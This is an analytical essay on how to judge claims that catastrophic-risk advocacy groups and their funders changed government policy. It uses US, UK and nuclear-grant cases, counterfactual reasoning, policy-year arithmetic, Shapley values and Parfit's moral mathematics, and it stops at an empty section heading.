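# Judging how much catastrophic-risk advocates changed government policy

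## What advocates say they achieved, and what such a claim means

Global catastrophic risks are events that could gravely harm human civilisation across the whole world. They usually include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and dangers from new technologies. Some organisations press governments to prepare for such events, and they and their funders report successes such as a law that Congress passed, a national strategy that took up their proposals, or a line of communication between rival powers that stayed open. A claimed win is a government decision that an advocacy group or its funder says the group helped bring about. Usually nobody disputes that the decision happened. It is harder to establish what part the group played, and "helped" can refer to anything from meeting an official to lowering the chance of nuclear war.

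### Who makes the claims and who has reason to check them

Global Shield is an international organisation that campaigns for policies to reduce catastrophic risk, at first in the United States and Australia. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a think tank in Whitehall, London's government district, that advises ministries on extreme risks and offers them what it calls "extra hands". Both address legislators, their staff, and officials in bodies such as the UK Cabinet Office and the US Department of Homeland Security. The circle of advocates is small, and some belong to more than one organisation. Rumtin Sepasspour, a cofounder of Global Shield, is also a research affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Staff at the Cambridge centre write policy responses jointly with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

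Philanthropic funders pay for much of this work. Founders Pledge, whose members give to projects that its researchers recommend, reports in *Reducing global risks* a grant of $550,000 to launch Global Shield. Open Philanthropy, another grant-maker, recommended two grants to Global Shield worth $2.32 million over two years. The MacArthur Foundation, an American private foundation, reports in *Nuclear Challenges* that it spent $100 million on nuclear policy between 2015 and 2020, building on $460 million that it gave over three decades to nuclear security more broadly.

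Donors need to know whether a claim of influence is true because the next grant may depend on it. The MacArthur Foundation's board used an outside evaluation as one of several inputs when it reviewed its nuclear strategy, and the foundation then made a final three-year, $30 million round of grants. A government that invites outside experts to comment on its drafts has reason to ask how much they already influence the final versions. Members of the public may ask the same about the laws they live under, especially if private donors paid for the advice. An advocacy group that misjudges its own record may repeat work that changed nothing.

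### Three cases

Congress passed the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. According to a summary by Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a research and advocacy organisation for Spanish-speaking countries, the government must assess global catastrophic risks, write a strategy under the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, test the strategy in a national exercise and make recommendations to Congress. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters had sponsored a separate bill that would have given the responsibility to the President. ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) dates that bill to 23 June 2022.

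The UK Government published its Resilience Framework, a plan to 2030 for preventing and preparing for civil emergencies, also in December 2022. The government reported on progress a year later, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the National Resilience Framework Implementation Update* (2023) welcomed new commitments that "largely reflect our recommendations".

The MacArthur Foundation's nuclear programme made 228 grants to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020. It aimed to end the production of material usable in nuclear weapons and eliminate stockpiles of it. The foundation hired a consultancy, ORS Impact, to evaluate the programme. The resulting report, *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), found progress on short-term outcomes but no clear path to the programme's goals for 2025 and 2030.

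### A ladder of claims

Claims of influence can be ranked by how much has to be true for them to hold, from access at the weakest to reduced risk at the strongest. This need not be the order of events, since a group can supply wording for a bill whose subject other people put on the agenda.

| Claim | What has to be true | What would help to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Gained access | Officials or legislators met the group or read its work | Diaries, invitations, attendance lists |
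| Put a subject on the agenda | They took up a subject they had neglected, partly because of the group | Speeches, hearings and questions before and after |
| Supplied wording | The group's text or ideas went into an official document | Dated drafts |
| Got a measure adopted | The group's work was part of what produced the formal decision | Papers and testimony from those who decided |
| Got it adopted sooner or in a stronger form | Without the group the decision would have come later or weaker | Earlier official plans and timetables |
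| Got it carried out | Officials did what the decision called for, partly because of the group | Budgets, staff, exercises, published reports |
| Reduced the risk | A catastrophe is now less likely or less severe as a result | Estimates of risk with and without the measure |

Access is the easiest of these to document. Founders Pledge reports that members of Congress met representatives of the Federal Emergency Management Agency and of RAND, a research organisation, at a summit Global Shield hosted in September 2024. In introducing a $100,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Founders Pledge also says that the think tank has "worked directly with senior government officials" for several years. Even if both statements are true, a donor could not learn from them whether any official decided anything differently.

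Nuclear issues gained ground on the congressional agenda during the MacArthur programme, for example. Gienapp and colleagues found that the grantees' proposals had reached senior staff of members of Congress, and that congressional engagement with nuclear issues had grown in some respects, though mainly among a few members.

Showing that a group supplied a policy's wording requires the drafts. In *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues wrote that they had commented on parts of earlier drafts of the Ministry of Defence's strategy for artificial intelligence. They welcomed commitments in the final text that "reflect our recommendations", including one to consider "extreme and even existential risks". This is good evidence that they had access at the right moment and that the text matched their advice. Only the successive drafts could show whether the phrase about existential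 risks was added before or after they commented.

Founders Pledge writes that Global Shield "worked with Congress to mandate" a new review of continuity of operations plans, which government agencies use to keep running in an emergency. That phrase could describe a group that drafted the provision and found it a sponsor, or one that sent helpful comments on a provision a committee already meant to pass.

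Clear claims that advocacy made a measure come sooner or made it stronger are harder to find. The nearest is for the UK Framework, with which the government lengthened the horizon of its National Security Risk Assessment, the internal analysis of the country's gravest threats, from two years to five for some risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, in its *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*, had wanted 15 to 25 years for chronic catastrophic risks, and also a government Chief Risk Officer, which the Framework did not include. The five-year horizon is a stronger measure, but crediting advocates with the change would require knowing what horizon officials had in mind before anyone pressed them.

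In the remaining claims, evidence for a lower rung of the ladder starts to stand in for evidence for a higher one. Founders Pledge recounts that Global Shield's summit discussed implementation of the US Act, and that "after the summit" RAND published the assessment on which the Department of Homeland Security based its own report to Congress. This shows that the advocates had access, and that an event the law already required came later, since Congress had ordered an assessment in the Act itself. It does not show that the advocates got the law carried out, though a reader could easily take it that way.

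The MacArthur Foundation makes the boldest claim, stating that its evaluators found the grantees had "a significant impact towards reducing the risk posed by nuclear weapons". It cites credible policy proposals, incremental decreases in the production and storage of nuclear material, and channels of communication that stayed open. The decreases in material bear modestly on risk, and the proposals and dialogues bear on it less directly. Gienapp and colleagues were more guarded in their own text. They wrote that the number of nuclear-armed countries and the number of weapons had not worsened, but that it was "hard to identify any contributory links" between the grants and those numbers. On the page presenting the evaluation, the foundation also cautions against reading it as an assessment of grantees' efforts in general.

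Claims can also get stronger as one organisation retells another's. When the UK published its Biological Security Strategy in June 2023, Rose, Nelson and colleagues began *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)* by saying they were "pleased to see many important commitments" in it. Founders Pledge's profile of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (cached in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*) links to that response to support the stronger claim that the think tank assisted the Cabinet Office, "leading to" the inclusion of its recommendations. The researchers at Founders Pledge may well have had other evidence, such as conversations with officials. But approval of a finished strategy is weak evidence of having influenced it, because a group will approve of commitments it wanted regardless of who put them there.

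### Attribution and contribution

Attribution means crediting one actor with an outcome or a stated share of it, while contribution means that the actor was one of the causes, with no share stated. A foundation that credited its grants with a third of a fall in plutonium stocks would be making an attribution. Gienapp and colleagues claimed only contribution. They wrote that grantees "contributed to" policy actions in the United States, Japan and Finland, including the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and the decision to fund research on running US naval submarines on uranium less suited to weapons. They gave no figure for the grantees' share in any of these actions.

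Contribution is the more modest claim, but it can still be false. If nobody read a group's memo, the group did not contribute, however closely the final law resembles the memo. The claim can also be true of a group whose absence would have made no difference. Suppose two groups send a senator's office the same clause and a staff member copies it from one of them. That group contributed, even though the staff member would otherwise have copied the clause from the other. A group can therefore prove its contribution without establishing the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the advocacy not taken place and everything else been the same.

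Donors would often prefer attribution, because paying $550,000 for a whole law is different from paying it for a tenth of one. But advocates work together, so their shares of the credit are hard to separate. Seven people from three organisations wrote the response to the defence AI strategy, and only one of them, Jess Whittlestone, worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The Founders Pledge profile cites that response when it reports that the ministry adopted many of the think tank's recommendations. The profile can fairly call them the think tank's recommendations, though they were also its partners'. But if all three organisations and their funders listed the strategy among their successes, anyone adding up the lists would count one decision many times.

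### Why the claims are hard to check

A policy has many causes. The UK Government's *Biological security strategy summary of public response* (2022) counted 61 submissions on behalf of 118 individuals and organisations, and policy teams drew on these as well as their existing views for the Biological Security Strategy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience traces the Resilience Framework to a commitment in the Integrated Review, the government's 2021 statement of security and foreign policy, and to a plan that Penny Mordaunt, then a Cabinet Office minister, described in July of that year. Covid-19 had also given every department a reason to think about preparedness. In Washington, several organisations took an interest in catastrophic risk. The Federation of American Scientists welcomed the Portman and Peters bill in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, though the two senators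 may have needed no persuading. Humanity Forward described its own plans for work with Congress on catastrophic risk in *Global Catastrophic Risk*.

Governments also make policy partly in private, so outsiders hear most from advocates, who have a motive to report success. In the methods annex to the nuclear evaluation published by the MacArthur Foundation, the evaluators explain that some grantees could not speak candidly because they had to protect confidential relationships in a field close to national security. Officials above the senior level were especially hard to reach, though their motives often matter most to a decision. The evaluators interviewed 77 representatives of grantees but only 21 American and European officials, most of whom the grantees had named or referred.

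The remaining obstacle is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the advocates. A medical researcher can compare patients who received a drug with patients who did not, but there is no second Britain with the same pandemic and the same ministers but no think tank recommendations. The problem is greatest when advocates claim to have stopped something from getting worse. Gienapp and colleagues judged the nuclear regime, the treaties, agreements and norms that govern nuclear weapons and materials, to be considerably weaker in 2020 than when the MacArthur programme began. They still credited the grantees with "palliative" progress, meaning that the grantees had softened the decline. That judgement required comparing the regime of 2020 with the one that would have existed without the foundation's grants, which they could only infer from interviews and documents.

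## What would have happened without the advocates, and how to divide the credit

To infer what would have happened without the advocates, evaluators usually start with the but-for test, which courts also use to decide whether a defendant caused an injury. An outcome would not have occurred without its but-for cause. An evaluator applies the test to a claimed win by imagining that the group never did its work, with history otherwise unchanged up to that point, and asking whether the government would still have made the decision. If it would have, the group was not a but-for cause, though it may still have contributed.

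An estimate of what would have happened without the advocates has to include how other people would have responded to their absence. If a think tank had not sent the Cabinet Office a paper on extreme risks, an official who wanted one might have asked a university instead. An evaluator who leaves out that possibility will overstate the think tank's influence.

### Chances, dates and wording

Advocacy can make a policy decision more likely without settling it, make it come sooner, or change what it contains. Each of these effects needs its own comparison with what would have happened without the advocates, so a plain yes or no rarely describes their influence well.

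An evaluator can rarely be sure that a bill would have failed without the advocates, so a claim that they caused its adoption is usually a claim about probability. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that even tiny changes in probability should be taken seriously. He cited an estimate that one vote in a large, closely fought state has about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a US presidential election. He argued that the vote may still be worth casting because the result affects some two hundred million people, and the expected benefit is the total benefit multiplied by the chance that the vote produces it. The same reasoning can justify work on catastrophic-risk policy that is unlikely to succeed, but it does not entitle anyone to claim the whole benefit afterwards. If a group raised a bill's chances from 30% to 31%, an evaluator will find almost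 no evidence of its influence.

Timing matters most where a decision was likely to come eventually. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act passed as part of the annual defence authorisation act, and sponsors whose provision misses one year's act can try again the next year. If Portman and Peters's allies would have kept trying, an advocate who helped pass the provision in December 2022 may have made it law one year sooner.

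An evaluator judging a change of content compares the measure as adopted with the version that would have been adopted without the advocates. Claims about the UK Resilience Framework are mostly of this kind. Ministers had committed to a resilience strategy in 2021, so some such document was very likely to appear, and the advocates' effect, if any, lies in particular passages, such as the longer horizon for the national risk assessment. Changing a measure's content can matter more than getting it adopted. For example, adding a budget to a bill that was certain to pass may do more than rescuing a bill that only requires a report.

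### Counting in policy-years

An invented example shows how far these refinements can shrink a claim. Suppose a measure before Congress would expire 20 years from now, whenever it passed. Its chance of passing now is 30% without advocacy and 50% with it. If it fails, it has a 50% chance of passing five years later, which would leave it in force for 15 years. A policy-year is one year with the measure in force.

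With advocacy, the expected number of policy-years is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 15 = 13.75. Without advocacy it is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 15 = 11.25. The advocates therefore gained 2.5 policy-years. The same result comes more quickly from

0.2 × (20 − 0.5 × 15) = 2.5

where 0.2 is the change in the chance of passing now, and the bracket holds the difference between passing now and failing now. Someone who credited the advocates with the whole law would count 20 policy-years, eight times too many.

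The answer depends heavily on assumptions that an evaluator can seldom observe:

| Change to the invented example | Expected gain in policy-years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| The measure gets no second chance if it fails now | 4 |
| The measure is certain to pass in five years if it fails now | 1 |
| Advocacy raises the chance of passing now only from 30% to 35% | 0.625 |
| Advocacy also raises the chance of passing later from 50% to 60% | 3.25 |
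| Failure now would lead for certain to a measure twice as strong in five years | −2 |

In the last row, the advocates' success does harm because passing a weak law now prevents a better one later. Fifteen years of a measure twice as strong would count as 30 policy-years, compared with 20 for the weak law, so passing the weak law loses 10 policy-years. Advocacy makes the weak law 20 percentage points more likely to pass. The 20-year lifetime is also an assumption, though researchers have measured how long adopted measures last.

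The figure of 2.5 policy-years is the expected gain before the campaign's outcome is known. Advocates and funders mostly report afterwards, and they mostly report wins. If advocacy never turns a pass into a failure, then out of every 50 times the measure passes with advocacy, it would have passed anyway 30 times and failed 20 times. Once the law has passed, the chance that advocacy was a but-for cause is therefore 40%, and the expected gain is 0.4 × 12.5 = 5 policy-years. An evaluator can fairly credit each win with 5 policy-years if they also count each failed campaign as zero, which brings the average back to 2.5. Valuing each win in a portfolio at 20 policy-years is the larger error, but valuing each at 5 and leaving out the failed grants also overstates the funder's effect, and is harder to notice.

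### Without this group, or without any group

"Without the advocates" can mean either without one organisation while the others carry on, or without anyone doing this kind of work. People often confuse the two, though they can lead to very different estimates of the advocates' influence.

Suppose the invented example has two advocacy groups. The measure has a 30% chance of passing now with neither group at work, 45% with either one alone, and 50% with both. Removing one of the two groups lowers the chance by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.625 policy-years, while removing both lowers it by 20 points, worth 2.5 policy-years. Each group could truthfully write that advocacy raised the measure's chances by 20 points, and a donor could easily mistake this for the effect of a gift to that group.

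A donor choosing whether to support one think tank needs to estimate what would happen without that think tank. A foundation deciding whether to enter or leave a field needs to estimate something closer to what would happen without any of the groups in it. The MacArthur Foundation's decision to end its nuclear programme was of the second kind, because it affected 88 grantees at once, and many of them could not have taken over each other's work.

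An estimate of what would have happened without one group also has to allow for another taking its place. *Shapley values* (Nuño Sempere, 2019) gives the example of the Iodine Global Network, a charity that promotes adding iodine to salt. If another organisation would have done the same work in its absence, its counterfactual impact is zero, however much good iodised salt does. Such replacement is plausible in catastrophic-risk policy, where the same people move among a few institutes. If the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had never opened, some of its staff might have advised the same officials from Cambridge.

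### A campaigner who does not know

1Day Sooner is an American non-profit that tries to speed up medical research and the use of its results. Its founder got the malaria vaccine decision he campaigned for, and has written about why he cannot tell whether the campaign mattered. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, but it is not a global catastrophic risk because it does not threaten civilisation as a whole. The case is still worth studying because the founder is candid about timing.

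On 2 October 2023 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended R21, a malaria vaccine that scientists at Oxford developed with the Serum Institute of India. The WHO still had to prequalify the vaccine, which means confirming that it meets the WHO's standards of safety and efficacy. Until then, neither UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, nor Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, could buy doses. The University of Oxford (2023) announced on 21 December that the WHO had prequalified R21.

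In the weeks before, 1Day Sooner had concluded from public documents and conversations with insiders that friction, and possibly political pressure, was slowing the process. It called on the WHO to publish a timetable, asked the philosopher Peter Singer to include the request in an opinion article, raised the matter with people involved in the decision, and encouraged journalists to ask about it. It also sent a draft of its *Malaria Vaccination Talking Points* to reviewers including the WHO and Gavi, ahead of a public version planned for the week of 4 December. The founder was expecting a decision in January at the earliest, and probably later, when a journalist forwarded him the WHO's press release.

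Nobody doubts that the WHO would have prequalified R21 sooner or later, so the whole claim rests on the date. 1Day Sooner's own *Malaria Vaccination Status Report* (2023), which it wrote just before the decision, contains the material for quite different estimates of when it would otherwise have come:

| When the WHO would have decided without the campaign | Basis for the estimate | Time the campaign would have gained |
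|---|---|---|
| About July 2024 | The WHO's usual target of some 270 days after a recommendation | About six months |
| January 2024 or later | 1Day Sooner's own expectation | Weeks, perhaps more |
| By the end of 2023 | Rumours among insiders, and UNICEF's "best case scenario" | A few days at most |

The six-month figure has some support from RTS,S, the only earlier malaria vaccine with the WHO's approval, which took about 270 days to go from recommendation to prequalification. But the WHO was probably already moving faster this time before the campaign began. In October, CIDRAP's *WHO recommends second malaria vaccine* reported that R21 should become available in the middle of 2024, and 1Day Sooner noted that this might be impossible unless the WHO finished prequalification by the end of 2023. In November, Gavi's *RTS,S vaccine pilot* described prequalification as already in progress and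 said the WHO had streamlined its processes so that experts could review the R21 data as soon as they arrived. The public campaign started only in December and could hardly have saved six months in under three weeks, though it might have hurried the last stage of a review that was nearly complete.

The founder's guess about how it might have worked fits that smaller effect. He thinks questions from major news outlets may have alarmed the press offices and made acting quickly more attractive. This is plausible, but he has no evidence from inside the WHO that it happened. His surprise at the date is also weak evidence, because a campaigner who expected January and got December would be surprised whether the campaign had worked or the forecast had been poor.

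Even a real gain of several weeks might not have brought vaccinations forward, because speeding up one step helps only if the later steps were waiting for it. *Malaria Vaccination Status Report* described prequalification as the current bottleneck, but Gavi expected that preparing doses for shipment would take a few more months after that, and countries still had to plan their programmes. If any of those steps would have delayed vaccinations until mid-2024 anyway, the earlier decision did not get children vaccinated any sooner.

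The founder regards his evidence on Project NextGen, the Biden administration's programme to develop better Covid-19 vaccines and treatments, as weaker still. 1Day Sooner had argued publicly for a successor to Operation Warp Speed, the crash programme behind the first American Covid-19 vaccines, and the administration then announced one without giving the group advance notice. He suggested to a funder that a group which cannot influence a decision from the inside might do the next best thing by building a public narrative that could lead to it. That may be a sensible way to campaign, but it is almost impossible for an evaluator to test whether it worked, because officials who had already made up their minds would have acted the same way.

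He contrasts both cases with an earlier campaign, at another organisation, to reimburse kidney donors for their costs. There he saw some of the Trump administration's text before it was published and could follow how officials were reaching their decision. He is fairly confident that they would not have made it without his work. Such access makes it easier to see what officials were weighing, but it does not show what they would have done without him. He also accepts that officials have reasons to flatter the people who lobby them.

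### Why but-for credit does not add up

Even if we knew exactly what would have happened without each party, we still could not divide the credit for a law by giving each party its but-for effect.

Suppose a law needed a senator to sponsor it, a committee chair to let it through and an advocacy group to draft it, and would have failed without any one of them. Each is a but-for cause of the whole law, so each gets 100% of the credit and the total is 300%. A blog post, *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, defends this kind of result with the example of a debate that a speaker wins by two judges' votes to one. The speaker and the two judges who voted for her are each responsible for the whole victory, since a different choice by any of them would have changed the result. These figures don't contradict each other, because each describes the effect of one person's choice, but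 it is a mistake to treat them as shares of a fixed total.

The error matters when funders compare costs. Sempere imagined a case in which a life is saved only if four parties each spend $5,000. Each can truthfully report that its $5,000 made the difference, yet saving another life in the same way would cost $20,000. Similarly, if four funders made equal grants that were all necessary to pass a law, and each reported only its own grant as the law's cost, the law would appear to cost a quarter of what it did.

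Credit can also disappear, as it does for the two groups that sent a senator's office the same clause. Suppose the senator is willing to sponsor it, so the law needs her and at least one of the groups. Either group's draft would have been enough without the other's, so the but-for effect of each group is zero. This is overdetermination, the presence of several causes that would each have been enough for the outcome. The senator gets 100% of the credit and the groups get none, although there would have been no law if neither group had sent a draft. Sempere's historical example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. By the but-for test, neither man affected whether it was invented.

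Some credit is also left unassigned in the milder example, where the two groups raised a bill's chances from 30% to 50%. Each group accounts for 5 points on its own, so 10 of the 20 points are credited to neither.

The practical danger here is what philosophers call the inefficacy argument. *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr 2021) describes its general form, in which an outcome gives nobody a reason to perform or avoid a single act that makes no difference to it. Two donors could reason the same way about the two advocacy groups. If each withdrew support because the other's group would supply the draft, the senator would have no draft.

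### The Shapley value

Sempere's remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing credit for a joint result. Each party's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could have joined.

The senator, the chair and the group that the law needed can join in six orders. In each order, the law passes only when the last party joins, so that party gets all the credit. Each party comes last in two of the six orders, so its average credit, called its Shapley value, is 1/3.

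With one sponsor and two interchangeable groups, the law passes as soon as the sponsor and one of the groups are both present:

| Order of joining | Party whose arrival completes the law |
|---|---|
| Sponsor, group A, group B | Group A |
| Sponsor, group B, group A | Group B |
| Group A, sponsor, group B | Sponsor |
| Group B, sponsor, group A | Sponsor |
| Group A, group B, sponsor | Sponsor |
| Group B, group A, sponsor | Sponsor |

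The sponsor completes the law in four of the six orders and each group in one, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The sponsor fails to complete it only when the sponsor comes first. With *k* interchangeable groups, the sponsor's share is therefore *k*/(*k* + 1), and the groups split the rest. Sempere found the same pattern for an organisation with one vacancy and several equally good applicants. (He gave the organisation 85.71% with seven applicants, which is the right figure for six.) Each group gets less credit when more groups could have done the job, which matches the ordinary idea that a contribution is worth less when it is easy to replace.

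In general, party *i* receives

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of parties, *S* runs over every set of parties that leaves out *i*, *s* is the number of parties in *S*, and v(*S*) is what the members of *S* would have achieved by themselves. The first bracket is the proportion of orderings of the parties in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds by joining them.

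The formula is the only rule with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, parties with identical roles get identical shares, a party's share of two projects taken together is the sum of its shares of each, and a party that never adds anything gets nothing. An equal split has the first three properties but would give credit to a group whose memo nobody read.

Each of the two groups that raised a bill's chances to 50% adds 15 percentage points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second. The rule gives each group the average, which is 10 points, or 1.25 policy-years. The two shares add up to the full 20-point increase.

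### The case for sharing credit this way

Sempere's main argument is that people who each try to maximize their but-for effect can produce less in total than people who maximize their Shapley value. He supposed that twenty people could either join one project worth 100 units that needs all twenty, or each run a small project worth 10. People maximizing their but-for effect will join the big project, because each can count all 100 units, and together they will produce 100. People maximizing their Shapley value will count only an equal share of the big project, 5 units each, so they will run their own projects and produce 200 in total.

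But-for credit can also reward waiting. In another of his examples, Alice and Bob can each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000. Alice waits until Bob has paid, then claims credit for the whole result because his money was already there. An advocacy group could do something similar by joining a campaign only when a bill needs one more endorsement to pass. The order of arrival does not affect a Shapley value, so a group trying to maximize its Shapley value would have no reason to wait.

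The rule also reduces the credit a funder can claim for leverage, which means persuading another funder to spend money. Sempere supposed that the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets, commits $1 million and thereby draws in $400,000 that the Gates Foundation would otherwise have spent on something half as useful. The charity's but-for effect is worth $1.2 million and the Gates Foundation's is worth $400,000, which adds up to $1.6 million, although their combined spending was worth only $1.4 million. The Shapley values are $1.1 million for the charity and $300,000 for the Gates Foundation. Advocates who want credit for the public money that follows a new law are also claiming leverage, and the government that raised and spent the money should keep much of the credit.

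*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* recommends the Shapley value for all situations in which people cooperate, calling it "indisputably correct" for them. It argues that most of the world broadly shares altruistic donors' goals, even where it does not formally work with them, so careless but-for reasoning leads donors to claim too much or too little credit and then make bad decisions. Others dispute the recommendation on two main grounds.

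### Who counts as a party

A Shapley value depends on which parties are counted, and an evaluator can list them in many ways. Sempere himself gives the example of an invented Indian state of 10 million people, where the government spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of the population and a charity raises this to 35% by sending reminders. If the government counts as one party, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's value drops to about 45,000, even though nobody has acted differently. Sempere found that the charity was cheaper per vaccination either way, at $0.40 or $2.20 compared with $17 or more for the government.

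Regrouping can favour advocates too, since a coalition could raise its share of the credit just by listing more member organisations. Seven people from three organisations together advised the Ministry of Defence on its strategy for artificial intelligence. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that the strategy's wording on extreme risks needed the ministry and every one of these advisers. The advisers get half of the credit if they count as one partnership, three quarters if they count as three organisations, and seven eighths if they count as seven individuals.

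Three organisations that would only ever have acted together can reasonably count as one contributor. It is harder to decide whether to include the voters who elected the senator or the scientists whose work everyone cited, and there is no natural place to stop adding contributors.

The rule also requires far more evidence than the but-for test. With *n* parties, an evaluator has to estimate what each of 2ⁿ possible combinations would have achieved, which means 32 estimates for five parties. The UK Government received 61 submissions on its Biological Security Strategy, and 61 parties can be combined in more than two quintillion ways. Sempere acknowledged the computational burden, which computers can get round by sampling. But sampling can't show what the ministry would have written after hearing only from, say, the ninth, twentieth and fifty-first submitters. The evaluator would have to establish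 thousands of such counterfactuals, when even one can be a struggle.

### What a donor needs for the next grant

The other objection is that dividing past credit fairly is a different task from choosing the next grant well. Parfit made this point long before Sempere's post, in a chapter called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". The first mistake he describes is the Share-of-the-Total View, which holds that each member of a group that does some good produces an equal share of it. He tested this view with stories about rescues.

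In one of them, a hundred trapped miners can be saved if four people stand on a platform to raise a lift. Four others are already available. You could join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten people single-handed. As one of five rescuers, your share would be twenty lives, which is more than ten, so on this view you should join. Ten people would then die needlessly, because the other four would have saved the miners anyway. In the next story, there are only three others, so the rescue fails without you, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the hundred would be twenty-five, so on this view you should go elsewhere, and fifty more people would die than if you had joined the rescue.

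In both stories the rescuers on the platform have identical roles, so a simple use of the Shapley value produces the same shares of twenty and twenty-five and leads to the same bad advice. Parfit proposed instead to choose the act that results in the greatest benefit to people, regardless of how many others helped to cause it. This applies the but-for test to a choice not yet made.

Donors to advocacy face both situations. Suppose a sponsor and two competent groups are already working on a bill, and either group would be enough. A third group of the same kind would have a Shapley value of 1/12, but a grant to it would change nothing. If a law needs three parties and two are in place, the third has a Shapley value of only 1/3, but the grant that brings it in would secure the entire law. A donor who compared that 1/3 with another project worth half a law would choose the other project and give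 up half a law's worth of benefit.

Defenders of the Shapley value can answer that this misuses the rule. If the other parties have irrevocably committed themselves, they no longer have a choice to make, and an evaluator should take their actions as given. That leaves one party, whose Shapley value equals its but-for effect. This is a fair answer, but it concedes the critics' point, because a donor who follows it will calculate the but-for effect of the grant.

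People still disagree about how often other people's choices are already settled. Large funders watch and deal with each other year after year. If one of them always leaves a project alone when someone else seems likely to fund it, the others will notice, and each may wait for the rest to go first. Parfit allowed for this too. He argued that someone who did the best act available to them individually may still have done wrong if they belonged to a group that could have done better together and they could have persuaded the others. So funders who can talk to each other can agree on a joint plan and ask what difference the whole plan would make. The single but-for test then works again, applied to the group instead of to one donor.

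### Credit for groups of groups

Parfit's discussion of overdetermination also offers a way to describe past wins without dividing the credit. He imagined X and Y shooting him at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference, given what the other did, but Parfit held that both acted wrongly because they killed him together. Likewise, he argued that someone may have a duty to do something that helps nobody by itself, provided that it and other people's acts together do good. By this reasoning, the two advocacy groups that sent the senator interchangeable drafts can truthfully say that together they made the law possible.

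A claim about what people did together needs a limit, or it could include anyone. It is equally true that Parfit would have lived if X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently. He therefore counted only the smallest group whose members, by all acting differently, would have prevented the outcome. This rule excludes Fred Astaire, and it would exclude an organisation that only put its name to the winning side. But it is awkward for the clause with two drafts. The senator could have stopped the law alone, so she is the smallest such group, and the two advocacy groups drop out again unless the evaluator takes her willingness as given. Parfit admitted that the rule also fails to single out one group when several are equally small. If five people stand on a platform that needs four, any two of them could have ruined the rescue by leaving, and no pair has a better claim than the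 others to be the group that saved the miners.

His critics have pressed him harder on whether these claims are consistent. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports two objections. Ben Eggleston argued that if an act can matter because it belongs to a helpful set, then mere participation matters, which Parfit had denied when he rejected equal shares. Frank Jackson doubted that people who care only about consequences are mistaken to judge acts one at a time. Eggleston's worry applies to advocacy. A group that says "We were part of the coalition that won" may have written a draft that would have been needed if the other had gone astray, or it may have signed a letter. These two kinds of group have only participation in common. In contribution analysis, evaluators deal with this by asking whether the advocacy was a necessary part of a package of causes that together sufficed.

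Parfit also separated the person who triggers an outcome from the person on whom it depends. In one of his cases, X tricks him into drinking a fatal poison, and Y, who knows this, kills him painlessly a few minutes before the poison would, as a side effect of saving someone else. Y kills him in the ordinary sense, but Parfit called X the real murderer, because he would have lived if X had acted differently, whereas Y only made him die a few minutes sooner. Advocates can be in Y's position when they prompt an agency to publish something that a statute already requires. They may have determined when it was published, but whoever got the requirement into the statute deserves more credit for the publication.

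Each method answers a different question, so a number for "impact" means little unless it comes with the method used. In the invented example, a single group could report 0.625 policy-years if it compared the world with and without itself, 1.25 if it used its Shapley value, 2.5 if it claimed the whole field's effect, or 20 if it claimed full credit for the law. Such differences already distort comparisons among organisations that encourage people to give to effective charities, where impact is easier to estimate. In 2026 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examined estimates from 22 of these organisations of how much of the money would have gone to those charities anyway. Among organisations that used roughly similar surveys, about 60% of the variation in estimates came from method, and the rest came from real differences among their donors. These organisations can at least ask each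 donor what they would otherwise have done with the money, whereas an advocacy group has to ask a government what it would have done without the advocacy.

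## What studies of lobbying in general suggest before looking at a case

An evaluator can learn something about a claimed win before speaking to anyone in government by finding out how often advocacy changes decisions of that kind. This frequency is called the base rate. Doctors also consider base rates when a patient tests positive for a rare disease, because most people who test positive may still be healthy.

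Base rates matter because a campaign that got a measure adopted looks, afterwards, like one whose measure would have been adopted anyway. Almost any group that worked on an adopted measure can say that it met officials, sent them a paper and later saw some of its ideas in the final text. If advocacy decided only one outcome in twenty, most groups with that story would have made no difference, and an evaluator who relied on the story alone would believe too many of them. The evaluator can instead start with the base rate as the probability that a campaign made a difference, then raise or lower it using evidence from the case, as in process tracing.

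An evaluator needs to know how often measures pass when someone campaigns for them and how often the same measures would have passed anyway. Researchers have mostly measured the first. Animal Ask, a group that does research for animal-welfare campaigns, reviewed the academic literature in *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying*. It found only one study that separated the effect of lobbying from the success rate without it, and that study covered a single issue in a single setting.

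### How often policy moves in Washington

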